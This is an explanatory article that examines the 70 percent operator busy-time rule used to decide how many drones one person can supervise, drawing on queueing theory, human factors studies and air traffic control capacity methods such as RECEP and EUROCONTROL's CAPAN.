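# The 70 percent busy-time limit for human operators and its use in deciding how many drones one person can supervise

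## What does it mean to be busy 70 percent of the time?

A common rule of thumb in human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines, is that people who supervise automated systems perform worse when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time. Designers of drone systems use this rule to decide how many drones to assign to one operator. If each drone needs a few minutes of the operator's attention per hour, limiting the operator's busy time also limits how many drones they can supervise, which affects how many operators a delivery company or army unit needs.

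Today, one person usually flies one drone. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, says US civil rules for small drones forbid one person to fly more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. It also cites military field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, although the operator's workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. Supervision starts to fail somewhere between one and 100 machines, and a single percentage that showed where would save a lot of testing.

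Whether 70 percent is that number depends first on what it is a percentage of, and researchers have answered that in quite different ways.

### Supervisory control and the busy-time ratio

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for machines, watches them and occasionally corrects them, while the machines otherwise run themselves. Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, quote the standard definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer". Because the programming is intermittent, one can time it and express it as a share of the mission, but it is much less clear how to time the receiving of information, which never stops.

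For an experiment in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) built a simulation in which one operator supervises four drones flying strike missions along preplanned routes. The operator follows their progress, replans when something unexpected happens, answers questions from a simulated superior in a chat window, and in some versions gives the commands to arm and fire. Between these tasks, the operator has idle time. In *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Nehme and Cummings (2007) treat this idle time as the resource that lets one person take on more vehicles. Fan-out, the usual formula for the number of vehicles per operator, is based on the same idea.

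Utilization, or percent busy time, is the share of a stated period that the operator spends on countable tasks:

$$U = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{T}$$

Here each $s$ is the service time of one task, the time the operator needs to finish it once started, and $T$ is the length of the period. Suppose a mission lasts 20 minutes. The operator spends 7 minutes assigning new targets, 3 minutes reading and answering messages, and 4 minutes changing routes. That is 14 minutes of work out of 20, or 70 percent. For the other 6 minutes the operator has no task to do and may, for example, look at the map.

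Dividing 14 busy minutes by a 20-minute period gives 70 percent, but it is harder to decide which activities count as busy, how to time them, and why the period should be 20 minutes rather than five.

### What counts, and who holds the stopwatch

Cummings and Mitchell count an operator as busy while actively engaged in a task, which includes perception, cognition and action. A minute spent thinking about a route before touching the mouse therefore counts as busy time.

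Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, used a narrower rule. Operators counted as busy only while they were dealing with a chat message or had a window open to compare schedules, identify a target, create a search task or approve a missile launch, so monitoring did not count. Thirty people each supervised four simulated vehicles through a four-hour mission designed to keep workload low, and by this rule they were busy 11.4 percent of the time on average.

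Hart also filmed them. They gave the display their full attention for 34 percent of the mission, watched it while eating, stretching or chatting for another 22 percent, and were distracted altogether for the remaining 44 percent. If only attentive watching counts as work, they were busy about 34 percent of the time. If half-attentive watching also counts, they were busy 56 percent of the time. Changing only the definition of "busy" can therefore change the result by a factor of nearly five.

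Listening raises the same difficulty. An operator who listens to a shared radio channel is doing something the whole time, but a task list will probably include only the calls that need a reply. European air traffic planners keep about 30 percent of a controller's time in reserve, and whether that time is free depends on how much watching and listening the task list already includes.

Monitoring should be counted as part of an operator's workload. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a simulation study set in a model of suburban Coventry, criticizes most earlier research for mixing monitoring with direct interaction. Its 24 participants only watched between three and nine automated vehicles and passed any that seemed to need help to a separate remote operator. Under Hart's rule, their utilization would have been close to zero apart from the handovers, yet the number of vehicles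 affected their awareness of the situation, which was best with five. Aerospace America reports a similar concern among operators who looked at static mock-ups of a ten-aircraft display in research at NASA's Langley Research Center. They expected the amount of information to spread their attention thin.

Busy time is also hard to record. Mouse and keyboard logs are inexpensive and continuous, but they capture actions and miss much of the operator's perception and thinking. Cummings and Mitchell's software tracked each participant's cursor and clicks, which showed when someone was dealing with a particular drone but not when that person had stopped thinking about the previous drone's problem and understood the new one. Pina and colleagues recommend such logs for interactive interfaces but advise against them for supervisory behaviour, because operators do not always act at once on what they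 attend to. Eye tracking gets closer to perception, but the data are noisy and laborious to analyse, and people can look at one thing while thinking about another.

An observer with a stopwatch can count reading and talking as busy time, but has to judge when each task began. Hart's video coding was a careful version of this method. Three raters worked from written rules and agreed completely on the five of 30 recordings they used as a check. Their agreement suggests that the rules could be applied consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the operators were busy, since someone staring at a map may be thinking about something else.

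The analyst can also use a table of standard task times instead of observing the operator. Lee, Kolling and Lewis (2011), in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, found in a pilot study of a simplified air traffic control game that people needed an average of 15.8 seconds to deal with five aircraft. They adopted 15 seconds as one unit of work and built their experiment from such units. With standard times, a planner can estimate how busy an operator will be before the system exists, but the estimate will be the same for a quick operator and a slow one.

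### The averaging window

Lee and colleagues were interested in a different weakness of the figure. An operator can reach 70 percent over 20 minutes by working for 14 minutes and resting for 6, or by working for 7 and resting for 3, twice over. Short spells of work with short pauses give the same average again. Recomputing the figure for each five minutes shows how much the average conceals:

| Pattern of work | Minutes 0–5 | Minutes 5–10 | Minutes 10–15 | Minutes 15–20 | Whole mission |
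|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes of work, then 6 of rest | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 70% |
| 7 minutes of work, then 3 of rest, twice | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 42 seconds of work, then 18 of rest, every minute | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

All three operators stay within a 70 percent cap measured over the whole mission. With five-minute windows, the operator in the first row exceeds the cap for the first 15 minutes, while the operator in the last row never does.

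In their own experiment, Lee and colleagues kept every operator's average busy time near 90 percent but varied the breaks from 7.5 to 30 seconds, lengthening the work periods in proportion. Busy time measured from the start of a break through the first 15 seconds of work was 67 percent with the shortest break and 33 percent with the longest.

Hart, like Cummings and Mitchell, divides busy time by the length of the whole mission, so the average can hide a very busy period. Hart's 11.4 percent of four hours is about 27 minutes of work. If all of it had arrived at once, the operator would have been fully occupied for that time, and the mission average would still have been 11.4 percent.

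### Offered load, taskload and workload

Three other quantities often pass for utilization, and the 70 percent figure means something different when attached to each.

Offered load is the amount of work that arrives per unit of time, measured by how long the work takes. Nehme and Cummings model the operator as the server in a queue, like a clerk at a counter. Vehicles that need help arrive at an average rate $\lambda$, the operator can serve them at an average rate $\mu$, and the offered load is $\lambda/\mu$. If ten requests arrive in 20 minutes and each takes 84 seconds, 14 minutes of work have arrived and the offered load is 70 percent. An operator who handles all of it within the 20 minutes is busy for 14 of them, so utilization is also 70 percent.

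With eighteen requests, offered load and utilization differ. The requests bring 25.2 minutes of work in 20 minutes, an offered load of 126 percent. Utilization stops at 100 percent, and the other 5.2 minutes' worth of requests wait, lapse or get rushed. An operator at 100 percent utilization may therefore be slightly or severely overloaded.

Engineers do confuse utilization with offered load. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, estimates how busy one person would be when looking after several robots at once. The calculation multiplies the number of robots by the seconds of help each one needs and divides by the length of a run. For a task with test tubes, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in a run of 1,365 seconds, so ten robots would occupy 30.8 percent of a shared operator's time. The paper labels this "average utilization", but the formula gives offered load,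 since forty robots would bring the result to 123 percent and no person can be busy more than 100 percent of the time. The appendix rightly cautions that such averages put no bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Taskload is the amount of work a situation imposes, such as the number of vehicles, messages and replanning requests. Workload is how loaded the person is or feels. Hart points out that someone who is easily overwhelmed may experience a moderate taskload as a heavy workload. Pina and colleagues also treat workload as dependent on both the person and the task.

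Nobody can observe workload directly, so researchers infer it from performance, ratings or bodily signals. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), for instance, used the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire that operators filled in after each session. Ratings are cheap and people accept them, but Pina and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a rating reflects a session's peak workload or its average. Pupils widen and heart rate becomes less variable as workload rises, but stress can also affect these signals.

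Utilization looks attractive next to these because an analyst can compute it continuously, even for a simulated operator, which feels no workload. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) used it this way in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* and called it a "surrogate" for workload. In their experiment with 74 participants, vehicles waited longer for attention when utilization was high.

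Utilization seems to be rightly called a surrogate for workload. An operator who spends 14 minutes of a 20-minute mission acknowledging routine messages is busy 70 percent of the time, and so is one who spends 14 minutes replanning strikes under threat, but few people would find the two tasks equally demanding. Directly after stating that performance degrades significantly beyond 70 percent utilization, Cummings and Mitchell concede that utilization is a "gross measure" because it does not distinguish between kinds of interaction.

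### The operator's own share in the figure

Operators have considerable control over how busy they are. Nehme and Cummings distinguish operators who leave a vehicle alone until it needs help from those who keep interfering with its automation, for example by insisting on drawing a route by hand when an automatic planner is available. Operators who interfere will be busier with the same vehicles on the same mission. In Hart's quiet mission, participants were busy 11.4 percent of the time, but required tasks took up only 1.87 percent, and the participants created the rest of the work themselves.

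Operators also miss tasks. Some of Cummings and Mitchell's participants forgot to fire on a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. The experimenters identified these lapses by looking for periods when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. The resulting waits averaged 264 seconds. A busy-time record can't distinguish these waits from spare capacity, so an operator who is busy 50 percent of the time may be keeping up with the mission or may be failing to notice tasks.

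Experiments that compare utilization with performance are hard to interpret because a struggling operator takes longer over each task, which raises utilization and keeps the other vehicles waiting longer. High utilization would then accompany poor results even if being busy did not itself worsen performance. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to vary the taskload deliberately rather than compare operators who happened to be more or less busy.

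## Why would performance fall before an operator is fully occupied?

Vehicles wait longer for help as an operator gets busier, even if the operator's speed and accuracy stay the same. Requests come at irregular times, so some arrive while the operator is dealing with another vehicle, and this happens more often as busy time rises. Mission results can therefore get worse well before busy time reaches 100 percent.

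Under heavy load, people also lose their place, hurry, overlook things and cut corners. A reported drop in performance above 70 percent busy time may reflect longer waits, worse work or both. It takes some arithmetic to see how much of the drop waiting alone could explain.

### The simplest queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the operator as a single server who handles one task at a time. Cummings and Mitchell defend this model for complex problems because people can switch between them quickly but solve only one at a time. Johannsen and Rouse, in *Prospects of a Mathematical Theory of Human Behavior in Complex Man-Machine Systems*, instead compared the operator to a time-sharing computer, in which some routine processes run by themselves while a scheduler divides attention among the rest. The single-server model is probably fairly accurate for someone replanning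 a route but less so for someone glancing at a map while typing.

The simplest model of this kind is the M/M/1 queue, which the engineer David Schmidt also drew on in his work on air traffic controllers. The first M stands for memoryless arrivals, meaning that requests come independently of one another at a steady average rate. The second M stands for memoryless service times. Most tasks are short and a few are long, and the expected time remaining on a task is the same however long it has already lasted. The 1 means there is a single operator, who takes requests in order and never turns one away.

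Let $s$ be the mean service time, $\lambda$ the average number of requests per second and $\rho = \lambda s$ the utilization, which equals the offered load as long as the operator keeps up. A new request finds the operator busy with probability $\rho$, and in that case the task in hand will last another $s$ on average. This contributes $\rho s$ to the mean wait, $W$. The request must also wait for those already in line. If $\lambda$ requests arrive per second and each waits $W$ seconds, there are $\lambda W$ of them in line on average, and serving them takes $\lambda W s = \rho W$. So

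$$W = \rho s + \rho W, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The table applies this to tasks that take 20 seconds on average.

| Utilization | Mean wait, in service times | Mean wait if s = 20 seconds | Extra wait per additional percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 60% | 1.5 | 30 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 70% | 2.3 | 47 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
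| 80% | 4.0 | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 90% | 9.0 | 180 seconds | 20 seconds |

Tasks wait longer as the operator gets busier, and each additional percentage point of busy time adds more delay than the one before it. The queue does not become endless at 70 percent or at any other level below 100.

The formula's curve seems to have an elbow, whose position depends on how the graph is drawn. On a square chart whose vertical axis ends at 10 service times, the curve becomes steeper than 45 degrees at a utilization of 68 percent. If the axis ends at 100 service times, this happens at 90 percent.

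### The deadline sets the ceiling

A mean wait of 47 seconds may be harmless or disastrous, depending on what is waiting. A drone circling over a field can stand several minutes of neglect, while one drifting towards an airport can't. So the useful quantity for a designer is the share of requests that wait longer than some deadline $t$. In the M/M/1 queue it is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \rho\, e^{-(1-\rho)t/s}$$

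The factor $\rho$ is the probability of having to wait, and the exponential is the probability that the wait, if there is one, lasts past the deadline.

Suppose again that tasks take 20 seconds on average and that at most 5 percent of them may wait past the deadline. With a deadline of 60 seconds, $t/s$ is 3. At 70 percent utilization, the share of late tasks is $0.70 \times e^{-0.9}$, or 28 percent. At 50 percent utilization, it is $0.50 \times e^{-1.5}$, or 11 percent. To meet the 5 percent limit, utilization has to fall to about 35 percent, where the share is $0.35 \times e^{-1.95}$, or just under 5 percent.

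With a deadline of 300 seconds, $t/s$ is 15. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time now misses the deadline for less than 1 percent of tasks. The share of tasks that miss it rises to $0.81 \times e^{-2.85}$, or 4.7 percent, when the operator is busy 81 percent of the time, and to 5.5 percent at 82 percent, so the ceiling is about 81 percent.

| Deadline | Highest utilization with at most 5% of tasks late | Share of tasks late at 70% utilization |
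|---|---|---|
| None may wait | 5% | 70% |
| 60 seconds | 35% | 28% |
| 120 seconds | 59% | 12% |
| 176 seconds | 70% | 5% |
| 300 seconds | 81% | 0.8% |

A 70 percent cap is therefore exactly right for tasks that average 20 seconds and have a deadline of just under three minutes. If the tasks averaged 40 seconds, the same deadline would lower the cap to about 48 percent.

Some real systems belong in the top row. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors who take control of automated cars when needed, and treats every request that they cannot serve immediately as a dangerous situation. With one supervisor and random arrivals, the share of such requests equals the share of time that the supervisor is busy, so keeping them to 5 percent means the supervisor can be busy only 5 percent of the time. Ten supervisors who take requests from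 a common pool could each be busy about 59 percent of the time and still meet the same limit, according to the standard formula for systems without a waiting line.

### Uneven tasks, priorities, bursts and small fleets

Memoryless service times are a convenience, and designers can replace them. Virtamo, in *M/G/1 queue*, a set of lecture notes, derives the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which holds for any spread of service times as long as requests still arrive at random:

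$$W = \frac{1+C^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot s$$

Here $C^2$ is the variance of the service times divided by the square of their mean. For memoryless service times it is 1, and the formula reduces to the simple one. If every task takes the same time, $C^2$ is 0 and the mean wait halves.

At 70 percent utilization, tasks that all last 20 seconds therefore wait an average of 23 seconds for the operator. If nine in ten tasks last 10 seconds and one in ten lasts 110, the average length is still 20 seconds, but $C^2$ is 2.25 and the mean wait is 76 seconds. With tasks of equal length, the operator would have to be busy 88 percent of the time before waits became that long. For an operator who mostly acknowledges messages but occasionally has to replan a whole mission, the rare long tasks cause much of the waiting.

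Giving urgent tasks priority shortens their wait but lengthens the wait for routine ones. *Modeling Supervisory Control in the Air Defense Warfare Domain with Queueing Theory* (DiVita, Morris and Osga, 2005) gives formulas for both waits when the operator finishes the current task before turning to an urgent one. Suppose all tasks average 20 seconds, urgent ones fill 20 percent of the operator's time and routine ones fill another 50 percent. By these formulas, urgent tasks wait 17.5 seconds on average and routine tasks wait 58. The average over all tasks is still 47 seconds, the same as without priorities. An operator who is busy 70 percent of the time can therefore respond to urgent requests as quickly as a less busy person would, provided the longer wait for routine requests is acceptable.

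A system can also reduce the number of requests that reach the operator. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), letting robots that needed help stay out of the queue cut the team's total idle time by up to 68 percent compared with serving every request in order.

Irregular timing causes the waits. If a 20-second task arrived exactly every 25 seconds, the operator would be busy 80 percent of the time and no task would ever wait. Bursts lengthen the waits. If an operator is busy 50 percent of the time in the first half of a long shift and 90 percent in the second, the average is still 70 percent. But most tasks arrive in the busier half, so the mean wait over the shift is about 123 seconds, compared with 47 if the load had stayed at 70 percent throughout.

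Operators also create some bursts of work themselves. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one person defends an oil platform with air, surface and underwater vehicles. When the operator sends a surface vehicle to inspect an unknown contact, they must look at the picture once the vehicle arrives and decide whether the contact is hostile. An operator who sends out several vehicles together may well have to assess several pictures together.

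In a small fleet, waits are shorter than the simple formula predicts. The formula assumes an endless supply of requests, but a drone that is already waiting for help does not usually send another. Suppose four drones each run for 80 seconds on average before needing 20 seconds of attention. The standard model for a fixed group of machines (with memoryless times) gives a utilization of 69 percent and a mean wait of 16 seconds, compared with 44 seconds in the simple queue at the same utilization. With six such drones, the operator is busy 88 percent of the time and the mean wait is 36 seconds, compared with about 150 in the simple queue. The wait rises much more slowly with utilization because the queue is limited by the fleet size. In the six-drone fleet, no drone can have more than five others ahead of it.

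Depending on these corrections, the mean wait for a 20-second task at 70 percent utilization can be well under 20 seconds or more than two minutes.

### A queueing model and a real operator

DiVita and colleagues compared their model with the record of one naval officer, the air warfare coordinator in a team of four. They used only the first 33 minutes of the 90-minute scenario, when the flow of tasks was steady. A task arrived every 42 seconds on average and took about 20 seconds, including the time to select it, so the offered load was about 48 percent.

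Between tasks, operators like the officer also study other displays, such as the tactical map, and may finish looking before they start on a new request. Ordinary queueing models leave out these periods, but DiVita and colleagues modelled them as "vacations" averaging about 8.5 seconds.

Measured waits averaged 20.3 seconds. The model gave 24.6 seconds with memoryless service times. When the researchers matched the actual spread of the officer's task times, it gave 20.4 seconds or slightly less, depending on whether they assumed priorities. In the fitted model, over 8 of those 20 seconds are spent waiting while the officer is occupied with another display. A measure of busy time that excludes monitoring would leave out the cause of that delay.

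The agreement is impressive, but it rests on one person and 46 tasks. The researchers took the task times from the same session they were trying to match, and the selection and "vacation" times from a simulated operator. So they mostly tested whether the queueing arithmetic fits a person at moderate load, and it seems to. They assumed throughout that the officer's speed did not depend on how busy the officer was.

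### Telling delay from worse work

That last assumption separates the two explanations for falling performance. In a pure queue, requests wait longer at high load, but the operator handles each one as quickly and accurately as at low load. If being busy impairs the operator, then the operator must take longer to finish a request after starting it, make more errors or take longer to notice problems. Someone who counts only targets destroyed or packages delivered cannot tell which explanation applies.

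Cummings and Mitchell separated the kinds of waiting in their four-drone simulation. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds while the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had missed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of waiting time in sessions with seven replanning events and 72 percent in sessions with thirteen. Queueing therefore caused less of the waiting than missed problems did, at least for the 12 people they tested. Some of the time they counted as unnoticed may have been silent thinking.

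Donmez and colleagues found something similar with a larger group. Their simulation of an operator reproduced the experimental data more accurately when attention-related waits grew with utilization. Neither result requires a break in performance at a particular load, and the psychological mechanisms behind them lead to quite different expectations about whether such a break exists.

### Switching costs

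An operator who switches to another drone has to recall where it was going, what it was carrying and what had gone wrong. Cummings and Mitchell believed this reorientation takes time, but they could not separate that time from the average of 82 seconds their operators spent solving each problem.

Better evidence comes from other jobs. *Load Effect on Service Times* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and colleagues, 2018) reviews studies of how workload changes how long work takes. Radiologists took twice as long to read a case right after a break as at other times. Emergency physicians became less productive when they had more than six patients at once, partly because they had to refocus on each one. Operators also have to choose their next task, and Johannsen and Rouse thought that weighing conflicting priorities might be a crucial part of the work, especially in urgent situations.

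Switching between problems should gradually lengthen service time as the number of open problems grows. Even a modest increase can have a large effect on the queue. If tasks that should take 20 seconds take 24, an operator expected to be busy 70 percent of the time will be busy 84 percent of it, and the mean wait will rise from 47 seconds to 126.

The feedback can even imitate a threshold. Suppose service time lengthens steadily with load, from 20 seconds for an idle operator to 30 for a fully occupied one. At a planned load of 50 percent, based on the 20-second figure, the operator is really busy 67 percent of the time. At a planned 60 percent, the true figure is 86, and at a planned 67 percent the operator is saturated and the line grows without end. I.e. waits explode near 70 percent of planned load although the person has slowed smoothly all along. (These figures are only an illustration,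 and a milder slowdown would put the collapse higher.)

Engineers build models on such curves. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) assumes that reactions are slow only at extreme utilization. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) describes a model in which the best rule for pacing tasks has a utilization threshold, even though service time varies smoothly.

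### Hurried decisions

People can work faster by accepting more mistakes. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* reports that this trade-off appears consistently in visual search under time pressure, including in tasks modelled on X-ray screening. A hurried drone operator might therefore keep the queue short and the busy-time figure low while making worse decisions, which waiting times alone would not show.

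Performance may start to fall long before time runs out. In *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, people solved pattern puzzles with no time limit, with 20 minutes or with 10. Twenty minutes was ample for most of them, yet their accuracy was about a third of a standard deviation lower than with no limit. Cutting the time to 10 minutes lowered accuracy by a further fifth of a standard deviation, but this difference was not statistically significant. If drone operators respond the same way, their errors should start to rise as soon as they feel pressed for time, and there is no reason to expect a sudden drop in performance at 70 percent.

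A worrying error for supervisors of automation is approving a machine's mistake. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces and then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system. When the system was wrong, people were less accurate under greater time pressure, and seeing the wrong answer reduced their accuracy further. But greater pressure did not make them accept more of the system's errors, although the researchers had predicted it would. The experiment was not a strong test of this, because the system made only two errors at each level of pressure.

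The experimenters set the time limit in all of these studies. A queue of waiting drones puts looser time pressure on an operator, who can sometimes ignore it, so the effect may not be the same size in drone supervision.

### Lost situation awareness

Operators must regularly update their situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. This is the best argument for a real threshold below full occupancy at which performance starts to fall. Suppose an operator must check each of four drones once a minute, and each check takes 5 seconds. The checks take 20 seconds of every minute, which leaves 67 percent of the time for tasks. If the busy-time log counts only tasks, the operator has to skip checks once logged busy time passes 67 percent. Drones with problems then wait until someone notices them.

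This mechanism therefore predicts a fairly sharp drop in performance near 70 percent busy time, but it also predicts that the location of the drop will vary with the fleet and the display. With six drones, the same checks take half of the operator's time, so the drop comes at 50 percent. With a display that raises reliable alarms, it might come at 90 percent. The explanation could not easily account for an experiment that found the drop at 70 percent with several different fleets and displays.

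Awareness can also fail at low load, and Cummings and Mitchell mention boredom and complacency. On the inverted-U curve, performance peaks at moderate arousal, so it would also fall when operators have little to do.

### Changes of strategy

Operators who see work piling up usually change how they work. The review by Delasay and colleagues gives many examples. Toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge cut short their conversations with drivers when traffic backed up, bank staff skipped paperwork after completing an order, and hospital doctors discharged patients earlier. In each case, service time fell as load rose, whereas switching costs would make it rise.

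If workers adapt in this way, their busy time should level off, perhaps at 70 percent, even as the taskload keeps rising. Waits grow more slowly than the queueing formula implies, but performance suffers on whatever the worker has stopped doing. A drone operator might accept the computer's route without checking it, or deal with urgent targets and let the rest lapse.

The plateau may end abruptly when there is nothing left to cut. One hospital study in the review found that patients' stays lengthened as beds filled up, then shortened as doctors discharged people early, and lengthened again above 93 percent occupancy, perhaps because the wards had run out of patients who could safely leave. That threshold was measured, but it is a share of occupied beds rather than of an operator's time, and it is much higher than 70 percent. The review concludes that people have no predominant response to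 load, only a set of mechanisms that different situations activate. If so, a single percentage is unlikely to suit every kind of operator.

Some strategies lower performance by keeping operators busy with the wrong work. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation highlighted periods in which several drones would soon need attention and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users were busy throughout, but they fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the mission. Late in the harder sessions, several difficult replanning problems arose at once and long queues formed.

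Performance also depends on how long an operator has been busy. *Modeling Load and Overwork Effects in Queueing Systems with Adaptive Service Rates* (Delasay, Ingolfsson and Kolfal, 2016) describes workers who speed up when load is high and slow down when it has been high for a long time. If operators behave the same way, one might easily manage 80 percent busy time for twenty minutes but struggle at 70 percent after three hours. A half-hour experiment would then show only the speeding up.

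## How did air traffic control arrive at a busy-time limit?

Air traffic planners needed a busy-time limit decades before drone designers did. They divide the sky into sectors, each handled by one controller or a small team, and decide in advance how much traffic each sector can take. *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, 2007) reports that the controller's time usually limits traffic before the available space does. So planners add up the time each flight requires of the controller, and consider the sector full when the total reaches a chosen share of the controller's time. Since the 1970s, they have set that share variously at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent, and one American team arrived at 160 percent.

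### Schmidt's queue

Later authors often trace the 70 percent figure to David Schmidt's *A Queuing Analysis of the Air Traffic Controller's Work Load* (1978). According to *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings* (Crutchfield and Rosenberg, 2007), Schmidt treated the controller as the server in a queue. Lee and colleagues report that he used simulations of air traffic control to find out how long the tasks take.

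Welch and colleagues report that a conflict, meaning two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other, took about 55 seconds of the controller's time. Each flight through the sector also required 28 to 46 seconds of routine work, depending on the type of sector. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the US, used the model to predict how many controllers and consoles it would need as traffic grew.

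Suppose 50 flights cross a sector in an hour, and the ten conflicts that arise take the controller 550 seconds in total. If routine work takes 28 seconds per flight, the controller is busy for 1,950 seconds, or 54 percent of the hour. At 46 seconds per flight, the total is 2,850 seconds, or 79 percent.

Two reports give different limits based on this study, and only one is near 70 percent. Lee and colleagues report that the average task delay rose rapidly as utilization went from 65 to 75 percent, and they say a 2007 missile-control experiment found something similar. Welch and colleagues report that the controllers considered a sector fully loaded when tasks took up 80 percent of the available time. Both reports can be true, since delays may already be long when controllers still feel they can take on more work.

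None of these three later accounts mentions a count of controllers' errors. Lee and colleagues describe the result as being only about how long tasks wait. The range from 65 to 75 percent is also a poor place for a threshold, because under the simple wait formula the mean wait rises more than twice as fast from 75 to 85 percent.

### The American task-time models

In the 1970s, the FAA also sponsored the Relative Capacity Estimating Process (RECEP), a model that the research institute SRI International built from much smaller pieces of work. *Validation of Air Traffic Controller Workload Models* (Robertson, Grossberg and Richards, 1979) explains how RECEP works and how well it performed at a real control centre.

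RECEP assigns a time to almost every task a controller does. Telling a pilot to change heading takes 2.9 seconds, and listening to a pilot's message about heading takes 2.4. Accepting an aircraft from the neighbouring sector takes 2 seconds at the keyboard, and changing a route takes 10. Resolving a conflict between two aircraft takes 60 seconds if their paths cross and 40 if one is overtaking the other. The analyst multiplies each duration by the number of times the task occurs and adds up the results.

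The times came from several sources. Princeton University had collected a large set of radio messages in New York, and SRI had timed keyboard entries with a stopwatch in Los Angeles. Looking at a radar screen is harder to time, so SRI showed controllers video recordings of real traffic and interviewed them. It concluded that a controller probably looks at each aircraft about once a minute, for 1 to 1.5 seconds. RECEP therefore adds 1.25 seconds of work per minute for every aircraft on display.

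Robertson and colleagues also made debatable choices about what to count. They left out brief acknowledgements such as "Roger", and dropped face-to-face conversations between controllers, which earlier versions had included, because they thought these didn't add fundamentally to the workload.

Earlier studies of several Los Angeles sectors had put the limit for a radar controller at 48 minutes of work an hour, or 80 percent of the time. For a two-person team, the limit was 66 minutes of combined work an hour, or 55 percent of the 120 minutes available.

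Robertson and colleagues came to doubt these limits after testing RECEP in Chicago, then the country's busiest centre, over four days in early 1978. They calculated the workload in 11 sectors from radio and computer recordings of busy hours. In five of them, experienced controllers also watched the work and rated its pace every five minutes. The calculated workload followed the ratings fairly well. The ratings accounted for 56 to 76 percent of its variance in four of the five sectors, but only 18 percent in the fifth.

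But the calculation often produced more than 15 minutes of work in a 15-minute period, because RECEP adds together the times of tasks that a controller can do at once, such as marking a paper strip while listening to a pilot. RECEP therefore measures offered load, and Robertson and colleagues concluded that it is an index of "busyness" and does not divide a controller's time into work and idleness.

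They then had to rely on judgment to set a new limit, because calculated workload rose in a nearly straight line with the number of aircraft, without any bend to show where controllers reached capacity. They used controllers' answers to a questionnaire to estimate how many aircraft would make the work in each sector "very heavy", then calculated how much work that many aircraft would bring. The average was 24 minutes of work in every 15, or 160 percent, and they recommended this as the limit. The ratings from the five observed sectors gave a similar figure, 25 minutes.

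Sectors vary widely around the average. In the Rockford sector, about 15 aircraft would make the work very heavy, bringing 19 minutes of work per quarter of an hour, or 125 percent of the time available. In the Vains sector, about 16 aircraft would do so, bringing 31 minutes of work, or 205 percent.

By the same method, a workload that controllers considered average came to about 11 minutes in 15, or 75 percent. A RECEP result of 70 percent would therefore mean a period slightly quieter than average.

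Robertson and colleagues checked RECEP only against controllers' opinions. Controllers called a load of 160 percent very heavy, but they may or may not make more mistakes at that load.

### Forty-two minutes in the hour

The 70 percent limit itself is a working rule at EUROCONTROL, the agency that coordinates air traffic across much of Europe. Its method for estimating sector capacity is CAPAN, short for ATC Capacity Analyser. Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003), in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation*, describe the steps:

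1. Analysts choose a representative day of traffic and run it through a computer simulation of the sector.
2. Whenever something happens that needs a controller, such as a flight entering the sector or asking for a new altitude, the program assigns the matching tasks to one of the sector's two controllers or to both.
3. Each task lasts a fixed number of seconds, which the analysts have agreed with operational experts beforehand.
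4. The program adds up each controller's task time for every hour.
5. The analysts repeat the day several times with random changes to the aircraft's entry times and performance, and average the results.
6. If a controller's tasks take 42 minutes or more of an hour, which is 70 percent, they count that hour as overload.

Below the limit, EUROCONTROL divides the hour into four more bands:

| Share of the hour | Recorded working time | Interpretation |
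|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 42 minutes or more | Overload |
| 54–69% | 32–41 minutes | Heavy load |
| 30–53% | 18–31 minutes | Medium load |
| 18–29% | 11–17 minutes | Light load |
| 0–17% | 0–10 minutes | Very light load |

Flynn and colleagues also give a shortcut that uses average times for a few broad kinds of task. Each flight takes 43 seconds of routine work, and each climb or descent takes 15 seconds. A conflict between crossing aircraft takes 70 seconds, and any other conflict takes 10. Suppose that 40 flights enter a sector in an hour, with 20 climbs or descents, six crossing conflicts and six others. The work comes to 2,500 seconds, or just under 42 minutes, which counts as a heavy load. One more flight needing only routine work would raise the total to 42.4 minutes, which counts as overload.

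One more routine flight is very unlikely to make much difference to the controller. The limit is a convention planners use to decide when to stop adding traffic, and it would be useful for this even if controllers' performance declined steadily with load.

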